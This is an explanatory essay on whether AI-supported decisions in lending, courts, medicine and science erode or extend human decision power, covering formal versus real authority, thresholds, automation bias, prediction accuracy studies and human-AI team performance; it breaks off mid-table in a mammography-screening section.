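# Does AI-supported decision-making erode human decision power or extend it?

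## What is decision power, and who can gain or lose it?

AI-supported decision-making means using software that predicts, scores or recommends to help settle practical questions, such as whom to release on bail, which patient to scan first or whether to lend. The software is decision support when a person makes the final choice, and the decision is automated when the software's output takes effect without anyone weighing the case first, though legal definitions can differ. Banks scored borrowers with simple statistics long before machine learning. Courts, hospitals, employers and welfare offices now use software in similar ways, and individuals ask chatbots about everyday choices.

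Decision power is the ability to determine an outcome. It includes setting the aim, weighing the evidence, choosing, and reversing the choice. People disagree about whether AI-supported decision-making takes this power away from humans or gives them more of it.

### One loan application, handled three ways

Suppose a courier asks her bank for $12,000 to replace a van. A loan officer could decide alone, after reading the accounts, asking about delivery contracts and judging how likely the courier is to repay. Or the officer could do all this while also seeing a computer's estimate, based on the records of past borrowers, that the courier's risk of default is 10%. Or the courier could fill in a web form, and a program could compute the same 10%, compare it with a cut-off and send the answer in seconds.

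The answer may well be the same each time. Breaking the decision into steps helps show who contributed to it.

| Step | Officer alone | Officer with a score | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Bank, loosely; the officer fills the gaps | Bank, and whoever chose what the score predicts | Bank, and whoever chose what the score predicts |
| Gathering facts | Officer | Officer and software | Software, from the form and existing records |
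| Predicting default | Officer | Software; the officer may adjust | Software |
| Setting the threshold | Officer, mostly in her head | Officer if the screen gives a number; bank if it gives a verdict | Bank |
| Choosing | Officer | Officer | Nobody at the time; the rule settles it |
| Acting | Officer | Officer | Software |
| Hearing an appeal | Branch manager | Branch manager | Whomever the bank appoints, if anyone |

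The threshold is the score above or below which a prediction triggers an action, here a refusal. When the bank introduces the score, the officer still makes the choice, which is the step everyone watches, but she no longer makes the prediction and may no longer set the threshold. When the bank removes the officer altogether, the aim and the threshold are still set by people at the bank, who decided them months earlier for every applicant at once.

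Engineers have long divided decisions into parts in this way. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that a designer can automate separately and to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They warned that automation changes the human operator's work as well as replacing part of it. Their list starts after somebody has set the aim and ends before the courier complains, so a bank could automate all four functions and still leave the steps at the start and end of the table to people.

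### Who signs and who decides

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The officer who signs without really deciding has only formal authority. Their everyday example is a company in which shareholders have little control over the board, top executives dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp proposals from the divisions.

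In their model a boss and a subordinate must pick one project from several, and neither knows at the start what the projects are worth. The boss finds out with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who knows picks her own favourite. A boss who does not know does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, because a blind pick could turn out much worse. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

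*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project and *α*, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of that value she can expect from his favourite. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Put in some invented numbers: if the boss is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90%, he settles 72% of the decisions, she settles 20%, and in the other 8% nobody knows enough to act. She may overrule him whenever she likes. She would usually be foolish to.

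Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including an overloaded boss and an urgent decision. A loan officer with sixty files on her desk faces both, with the score in the subordinate's role. Unlike the subordinate in their model, software has no interests of its own, so in the bank *α* measures how well the aim that people built into the score matches the bank's. If a vendor trained the score to predict any missed payment within a year, but the bank cares about money lost over five, an officer who follows the score without question is pursuing the vendor's target. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) extends the point to language models, which give reasons for their proposals. Managers who receive a ready-made list of options and framing of the trade-offs can lose real authority even if they keep formal sign-off.

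Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, added an AI to the same model and asked who should have the last word. Their answer depends on how much effort the person puts into finding the right project. In a simple version, if the AI has the last word and finds the right project 80% of the time, the person works only hard enough to know the answer 20% of the time. If the person has the last word, that figure rises to 60%, assuming the AI's pick is worth half as much to her as her own. In both cases, the person is less informed when the AI is better, and she may "fall asleep at the wheel".

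This can leave the organisation worse off than with no AI. If a person's interests match the organisation's exactly and she would always have found the answer unaided, then by the same equations, adding an AI that has the last word and succeeds half the time leaves the organisation with only three quarters of what it had before. Few real employees are that reliable unaided, so the size of the loss means little. The mechanism is harder to dismiss. A person's real authority depends on what she finds out, and the AI she works with partly determines how hard she tries to find out.

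### The power in a cut-off

Control depends on more than information. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb separate prediction from judgment, by which they mean working out the payoffs, or how good or bad each possible result would be. A threshold expresses such a judgment as a number.

Take 100 applicants who all want the same $12,000 loan, with invented risks of default.

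| Applicants | Risk of default for each | Expected defaults if the bank lends to all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 0.8 |
| 30 | 5% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 30% | 3.0 |

If the bank lowers its cut-off from 20% to 8%, it refuses thirty people instead of ten, lends to seventy instead of ninety, and expects 2.3 defaults instead of 4.3. The predictions stay the same, but twenty more people are refused loans, including the courier. By the bank's own figures, eighteen of those twenty would have repaid.

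The right cut-off depends on how much a default costs. If the bank earns *g* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *l* on one that goes bad, it can expect to profit from lending at risk *p* when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pl*, or equivalently when *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). Suppose *g* is $1,000. If the bank can sell the van and recover most of its money, so that a default costs $4,000, the cut-off should be 20%, and lending to the twenty people in the middle earns an expected $10,000. If a default costs $11,500, the cut-off should be 8%, and lending to the same twenty loses an expected $5,000. A lender that also counted what the van is worth to the courier would set a higher cut-off. Nobody can work out from records of past borrowers how much that value ought to count, so somebody has to choose, and that person has power over the twenty people without meeting them or changing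 any prediction.

Screen design partly determines who sets the threshold for a decision. An officer who sees "10%" can apply her own threshold, but if she sees a red flag instead, she gets someone else's threshold along with the prediction and may not know that the two are separable. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022), in *From prediction to transformation*, expect very accurate predictions to move decision rights to wherever judgment is still needed, possibly to different people in a different place. In the bank, decision rights could easily move from the branch to the risk department.

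### Whose power?

The officer, the courier, and the organisation that buys, builds or configures the system each had some power. The bank was deciding about the courier, but she could choose what to tell the officer, argue her case, and appeal. Each party's power can change separately, and a gain for one can be a loss for another.

If head office fixes the cut-off at 8% and forbids exceptions, the officer loses most of her discretion and the bank gains control over its branches. The courier loses the chance to explain that she signed a delivery contract last week, which isn't in any database yet. But if the officer dislikes people of the courier's background, the same rule may protect the courier. Athey and colleagues describe a similar case in hiring, where a manager may want to discriminate by race or gender but may also notice things about an applicant that are missing from the CV. A firm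 that removes the manager's discretion stops the manager from acting on either the prejudice or the extra information.

"The organisation" can itself be several parties. Park describes three levels of control over a commercial language model: the vendor trains it towards chosen values, the customer organisation writes the prompts and workflows, and the user asks the questions and judges the replies. Customers can change their prompts and workflows but cannot undo the vendor's training. Park calls the range of recommendations they can still obtain the behavioural feasible set. Park gave models 20 two-option business scenarios and legitimate reasons to change their recommendation. A version of Meta's Llama with alignment training, the fine-tuning towards the vendor's values, was substantially less able to switch than the version without it. Leading commercial models were about as rigid as the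 aligned version or more so, though this evidence is indirect because vendors do not release versions without this training. A bank that buys such a model to control its branches may still be giving some control to the vendor.

The courier is the easiest to overlook. People may not even know that software has judged them. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes the resulting imbalance between them and those who design, deploy or control the systems. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes research on human control for usually focusing on whether the judge or caseworker still exercises sound judgment. Ji would ask whether the person affected by the decision can understand, question and reshape it.

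### Overriding the system, and failing to

An override is a person's decision to depart from a system's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it, or despite evidence that it is wrong. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, report that decades of research have found this bias in experts as well as novices. They add that a British official who defers blindly to a system risks unlawfully giving away discretion that Parliament gave to the office.

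Deference alone does not prove bias. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model accepts proposals because she has good reason to think the subordinate knows more. An officer who has watched a score perform well for years may defer for the same reason. She shows automation bias if she does not look at the courier's signed contract on her desk. The EDPS argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if that person formally makes the decision. Some writers call this "quasi-automation".

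A right to override an algorithm also gives people little power by itself. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined their level of support. Advisers were allowed to change the category. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers therefore had formal authority but very little real authority. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks for the missing conditions: a job description that mentions overriding, a cap on workload, and the right to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

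### Labels for human oversight

Human oversight covers any arrangement in which people approve, monitor, correct or audit a system's decisions. The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* popularised three labels for it. A human *in the loop* can intervene in every decision, and in practice the phrase usually means that a person approves each case. A human *on the loop* monitors a system that runs by itself, and can step in. A human *in command* sets the aims, decides whether to use the system, and audits the results.

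Usage is looser than this suggests, partly because the term "human in the loop" comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human must prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where human feedback trains the next model. Somebody who labels data for a future credit model is in the loop in the machine-learning sense but has no say over the courier's loan.

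Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test, which is whether the process would produce anything without the person. A loan officer is in the loop if the loan cannot go out until she signs. If it goes out by default and a supervisor can stop or change it, the supervisor is on the loop. Baum and Laux count only the supervisor's role as oversight, because the officer is part of the process that needs overseeing. The supervisor may watch decisions live or review them later, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls asynchronous. If the review is monthly, the courier who was refused a loan may have sold her van before anyone looks at her case.

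### The erosion view and the extension view

On the erosion view, people lose power at the steps nobody watches. Somebody turns need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and opportunity into an eligibility threshold, and those choices shape what the officer can reasonably do before she sees a case. She has no time to contest them, and as she stops making her own predictions, she also loses the knowledge she needs to contest them. Eventually she still has the right to override the system but cannot use it. The courier may appeal against the result but cannot challenge the terms that produced it. Ji calls the general condition an illusion of opting, in which people seem to face a meaningful choice while the capacity they need to make it weakens. This can happen even when they have plenty of options and feel no coercion. Control also passes to fewer people. Thousands of officers once made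 separate judgments, some of them bad. Now one setting at a bank or a vendor applies to everybody, so a mistake in it affects everybody, and the people with the least money and the fewest advisers are the least able to recover.

The extension view starts from the limits on what people could do before. A loan officer who relies on a hunch has the right to decide but little control over whether the loan turns out well. She remembers a few hundred borrowers, while a computer can draw on millions, and she can't give every file her full attention. Park writes that a general-purpose model can help a manager in that position by sorting incoming cases, proposing options that would otherwise take a lot of searching to find, condensing long documents and letting her test "what if" questions. When a computer makes the predictions, she also has more time to work out what matters and how much, which was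 always her job, and better predictions let her judgment achieve more. Neither the courier nor the bank could inspect the threshold the officer used to keep in her head, but people can read a written cut-off, argue over it and change it for every branch in an afternoon. The courier gains as well, because she can ask a chatbot to go through the bank's offer line by line, which used to take an accountant. Handing work over is also a use of power, as it is when a boss delegates a file and can ask for it back.

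## What do larger data samples and faster analysis add?

The extension view starts from the claim that a computer can draw on far more cases than a person can remember, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a doctor has given 200 patients a drug that causes a serious side effect in 5% of people. Statisticians use the standard error to measure how far chance is likely to push an estimate away from the true rate:

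√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of cases. For this doctor it comes to about 1.5 percentage points. She should expect ten side effects among her patients, but she could easily have seen six or fourteen, and come away believing that the rate is 3% or 7%. For a register of 200,000 patients, the standard error is about 0.05 points.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a thousand times as many cases reduce it only about 32 times. The difference between 5% and 5.05% will rarely change a prescription. A large sample helps more when the doctor asks about patients like the one in front of her. If she sorts her 200 patients into ten equal groups by age and kidney function, each group has 20 people and the standard error rises to nearly 5 points, about as large as the rate itself. The same groups in the register have 20,000 people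 each and a standard error of 0.15 points. A large sample also helps with rare conditions. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that none of the doctor's 200 patients has had it, while the register should contain about 200 cases.

Doctors learn from textbooks, trials and colleagues as well as from their own patients, but few textbooks cover one patient's exact mix of diagnoses, drugs and test results. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a set of models trained on the records of 118 million patients. The researchers work at Microsoft, Yale and Epic, which sells hospital record software. Comet predicts the next event in a patient's record, such as a diagnosis or a lab result, and repeats this to simulate possible futures. Across 78 tasks, predictions improved as the models and the training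 data grew. The largest model generally matched or beat models built for a single task, though it did worse at predicting heart attacks and strokes in people treated for high cholesterol.

### Recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise

A register helps only with facts that somebody has recorded. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, write the difference between software and a judge as follows:

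software's prediction = *f*(*X*)

judge's prediction = *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*)

*X* stands for recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. *U* stands for facts the judge can notice but the software has no record of, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. *ε* is noise, which is anything that sways the judge but has little to do with the outcome, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness. *f* and *g* describe how the software and the judge, respectively, turn all this into a prediction. In the courier's case, *X* includes her accounts, *U* includes the delivery contract she signed last week, and *ε* includes the loan officer's bad night's sleep.

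A crude rule can beat an expert who knows more if the expert's judgment is noisy. Suppose the officer and the software use *X* equally well, and the officer also reads *U* perfectly but adds some noise. The software's error is then whatever *U* would have changed, and the officer's error is the noise. If unrecorded facts typically shift a borrower's risk by 3 percentage points and noise shifts the officer's estimate by 5, the software's average squared error is 9 and the officer's is 25. The software is more accurate, even though the officer has more information. If she could cut her noise to 2 points, her squared error would fall to 4 and she would be more accurate than the software.

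Real judges may not use much of *X*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment in which a two-factor rule best matched the bail decisions of about three quarters of participants. They also report that when Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only to imitate bail judges, the model did better at reducing crime than the judges did, presumably because it followed their general policy without their inconsistency.

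### Formulas against experts since the 1920s

People compared formulas with experts before they had computers. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board on a way to predict who would reoffend. He scored each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

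Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Burgess then compared his points formula with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists in a sample of 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for the formula. When they predicted a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the formula. The formula therefore matched or narrowly beat the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. But the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the formula made a prediction for every man.

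The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed comparisons of clinicians and statistical rules in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and concluded that, given the same information, the rules are seldom worse and often better. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found formulas about 10% more accurate on average across studies of health and behaviour. In Recht's summary of their 136 comparisons, the formula was clearly better in 46%, the two were about level in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. A 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar pattern in 48 comparisons, with 52% favouring the formula and 10% the clinicians. When the two perform equally well, the formula is usually much cheaper.

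Meehl did not want to get rid of clinicians. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, single out his distinction between gathering data and combining them. A clinician may be the only one who can notice that a patient hesitates before answering. Once she writes it down, the fact moves from *U* to *X*, and a formula can weigh it with the other data. A loan officer does the same when she types the courier's new contract into the system, still gathering the evidence but no longer weighing it.

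Meehl also considered facts that nobody thought to put in the table. Suppose Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this week he has a broken leg. Any sensible person would predict that he will stay home. Meehl accepted this, but said somebody should count how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different. If their exceptions are less accurate than the table's predictions, they should stop making them.

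Recht thinks this scoring method determines the winner in advance. A common score squares the difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. If two of the twenty applicants on the bank's list whose recorded facts put them at a 10% risk default, predicting 10% for all twenty gives an average error of 0.09, while predicting either 0% or 20% gives 0.10. The best single prediction is the group's own rate, and an officer who varies her predictions within the group without knowing anything extra should expect to do worse. So once somebody has chosen the outcome to predict, the facts to record and the score, the best procedure follows mechanically, which Recht calls "metrical determinism". Whoever makes those choices therefore holds much of the decision power. The score also measures the bank's average error, while the courier cares about her own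 loan. Recht's argument applies only to questions with a short list of possible answers, and Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones.

### Wrong targets and biased records

A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. If the records measure the wrong thing, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it.

A 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted future health costs and treated them as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one costs $8,000 a year because she sees specialists and the other costs $5,000 because he can't get time off work to see one. With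 more data, the software would predict both costs more accurately and rank him below her more reliably. The remedy is for a person to choose a different target for the software to predict. The software in that study is now old, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, still lists badly chosen proxy measures among the characteristic errors of clinical software.

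Courts have a similar difficulty measuring crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, although many crimes go unreported and arrests depend partly on police resources. If people in two districts offend equally often but police in one district catch twice as many of them, a model will rate people in that district as twice the risk, however many years of records it has. They put more trust in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as failure to appear in court.

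Some outcomes are never recorded. A court cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released, and a bank that refuses everyone above an 8% risk cannot find out that eighteen of the twenty people in the courier's group would have repaid. If the bank trains its next model on its own loans, the data will cover only people it accepted, and another ten years of lending will only add more people of the same kind. To learn about the others, it would have to lend to some of them.

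### A sepsis model in other people's hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that warned staff which patients were likely to develop it, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Such models are judged by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Epic's own tests at three sites had suggested an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside validation that Sánchez reviews found 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and got 0.65. Results also varied widely between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic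 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing, to 0.83.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons. The developers had tested the model against non-clinical labels for sepsis, and it did not work well across hospitals. It also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the warning was partly based on their own suspicion. The model's weights were also fixed, so it could not adjust to a new hospital or a new kind of patient. Recht describes this as a general weakness of statistical rules. Technology companies retrain their models constantly, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within years.

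Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital trains it on local data, and it predicts sepsis using a clinical definition. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version at every site. This is good evidence that people can correct a poor prediction target and a poor fit to local patients, though they don't always do so promptly. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using the new version and more than 100 still using the old one.

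Even the new version produces many false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits and stays in the analysis involved sepsis. A threshold that catches 60% of these flags about 25 of the 41. It also flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163, so only 13% of those flagged involve sepsis. At the best site, 26% did. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the four systems, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many more patients or get far more alarms.

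### Outcomes that nobody predicts well

Predictions can be poor even when the target is right and the records are good. In the Fragile Families Challenge, held in 2017 and published in 2020, hundreds of researchers competed to predict how American children and their families would be doing when the children were 15, using data collected on more than 4,200 families since the children were born. The organisers scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving everyone the average. The best scores, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent would be laid off.

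Machine learning has improved a great deal since 2017, but a follow-up on the same families found similar results. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. The median score was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model predicted no better than the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including household income at 0.53, but the typical gain over a simple regression with one variable was 0.01. They used established methods and leave open how well newer models, trained in advance on many kinds of tables, would do.

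A small survey might have too few cases. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested this through a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some could train their models on government register data for about four million people. Others had a survey with known outcomes for only 987 people in the training set, but it had asked them whether they wanted a child and when.

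Sivak and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1, combining the share of actual births it found with the share of its predicted births that happened. The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which explains part of the gap, but the register model still made larger errors when both models predicted for the same people. A language model and another transformer, trained on the registers, did slightly worse than older methods. Beyond about 100,000 people, adding more barely improved the register model. Four million rows of *X* did not make up for leaving out one question that the people in the data could answer.

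Chance limits how well even a perfect model can predict. Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of luck in conceiving, avoiding pregnancy and carrying a pregnancy, and estimated that no model could score above about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey data.

This doesn't suggest that a caseworker would predict better, since chance limits her predictions too. But it does mean that when an agency acts on a weak prediction, the result for each person depends heavily on where someone set the threshold.

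### What speed and low cost change

Software can change who decides what, even if it predicts no better than a person, because it is fast and cheap. Suppose a courier wants a $500 loan for new tyres, and a loan officer's assessment costs the bank $50. The loan might not earn that much in interest, so the bank doesn't offer it. If software can assess her for a few cents, the bank can offer the loan. But it can now also re-score all its borrowers every night and cut their credit limits by morning, which it could never have paid officers to do. The courier gains the option to borrow but also becomes subject to a decision that nobody used to make about her. Governments have also used fast, cheap automated assessment to send out debt notices in bulk.

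Whether faster analysis saves people time depends on how much work its output creates for them. Both of Epic's sepsis models scored every patient every 15 minutes, which no ward could ask a doctor to do, and the typical patient at Michigan received 93 scores. But staff have to respond to the high scores. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would need to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores, depending on the hospital, to find one that came within four hours of sepsis. They advise hospitals to silence repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. Software can also take over some of the skilled work, and Sánchez reports that it cut the work of reading scans by 44% in a Swedish mammography trial.

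In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, most of them at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Hall notes that the researchers recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and all these figures are the scientists' own estimates. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas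 the biggest question for science funders.

Checking is harder in some subjects than in others. A computer can test a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and try it in a living system to test a prediction about it. Lending is closer to biology, since a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, so the true rate of checking could be higher.

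A scientist with more hypotheses than she can test has to choose among them, and she can leave part of that choice to the software too. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they usually brought the idea themselves and asked for help refining or judging it.

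## Do people decide better with AI, and better than the AI alone?

A loan officer who uses an AI score may decide better than she would without it, but still worse than the AI would alone. Researchers therefore make two comparisons. *Augmentation* means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that a person with AI performs better than either would alone. If a hospital must have a doctor make the diagnosis, augmentation is enough to justify buying the software. A bank that is free to automate its loans and cares only about accuracy would want synergy before it kept paying the officer.

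Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured differences in performance from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), an effect called augmentation. They found no synergy, which would require people with AI to outperform both people alone and AI alone. In 171 further comparisons from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

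Hedges' *g* puts very different experiments on one scale. Essay marks and diagnostic accuracy come in different units, so the analyst divides each difference by the spread of the scores:

*g* = *J* × (average score with AI − average score without AI) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average. *J* corrects for small samples and is about 0.96 when each group has ten people. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.53 means a gain of 5.3 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would then score higher than about 70% of the people without it. A *g* of −0.35 on the same test would mean a loss of 3.5 points.

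These averages don't describe any particular job. Real differences between experiments, rather than chance, accounted for about 93% of the variation in the augmentation results and 94% in the synergy results. The experiments involved different tasks, people and software, and both faster and more accurate answers counted as gains. The synergy figure also comes from only 54 experiments, and the shortfall shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out the outliers. The comparison is also slightly biased against the team, which has to beat whichever of the person or the AI did better alone in each experiment. Even if the two are equally good, one will score higher by luck.

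Two years earlier, the same researchers found the same pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly on older systems that classify or predict. It found augmentation of 0.64 and a shortfall from synergy of 0.23. Almost no study appears in both analyses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a reanalysis of the same data would be. The gap has not closed as AI has improved, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether the gap has grown.

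AI agents did most of the 2026 analysis. They searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers, and they will repeat the process as new papers appear. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent from a different model family also checked samples of 30. That agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring, but finding no such errors in a sample of 30 is still compatible with errors in nearly a tenth of all the papers.

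The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work in English. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models weaker than current ones. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, which can happen when small studies that find little or no gain go unpublished. Another test, however, found no sign of missing studies.

### Corrected answers and spoiled answers

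A person can decide better with an AI's help than without it and still be right less often than the AI alone. We can see how by sorting 100 decisions by whether the AI was right and whether the person's final answer was right.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Kept | Spoiled |
| **AI wrong** | Corrected | Missed |

The AI's accuracy is the kept answers plus the spoiled ones. The team's accuracy is the kept answers plus the corrected ones. The kept answers appear in both, so

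team accuracy = AI accuracy + corrected − spoiled

This is only bookkeeping, so it holds for any task with right and wrong answers.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. Seeing the prediction therefore raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but left them 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. For every 100 reviews, they must have rejected four more correct predictions than incorrect ones, though these totals don't show how many of each they rejected.

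Each review in this task is either fake or genuine, so a person who overrides the AI either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a correct one with a wrong one. She improves on the AI only if more than half of her overrides are right. Meehl wanted researchers to count how often clinicians were right when they departed from a statistical table.

The same researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of birds, using the same design and participant pool and an AI that was again 73% accurate. People alone scored 81%, and people with AI scored 90%. The AI made 27 mistakes per 100 answers, so people must have corrected at least 17 of them and wrongly rejected at most 10 of its right answers.

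Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. A rough calculation fits this explanation. If the person and the AI made unrelated errors, at least one of them would have been right on about 88 of 100 reviews and 95 of 100 birds. The teams got 69 and 90 right, so when either had the right answer, people usually chose it for the birds but often didn't for the reviews.

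Overriding an AI well becomes harder as the AI improves. For example, a person might correct half of an AI's mistakes but also change a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones.

| AI alone | Corrected, per 100 | Spoiled, per 100 | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 13.5 | 7.3 | 79.2% |
| 83% | 8.5 | 8.3 | 83.2% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 9.5 | 88.0% |

She is equally skilled in every row. But as the AI improves, she has fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. By the last row, the organisation would get more accurate answers without her. To be useful again, she would have to override the AI much less often, and only when she had a very good reason.

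The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they rarely are. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is usually much worse than a false alarm, so researchers count the two separately.

### Breast screening in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the scans that need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or reading with AI.

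In the AI group studied in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to finish their own reading before switching the marks on. For roughly the top 1% of scans, they were told to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists made the final decision on every recall.

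Gommers, Hernström and colleagues then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
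| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
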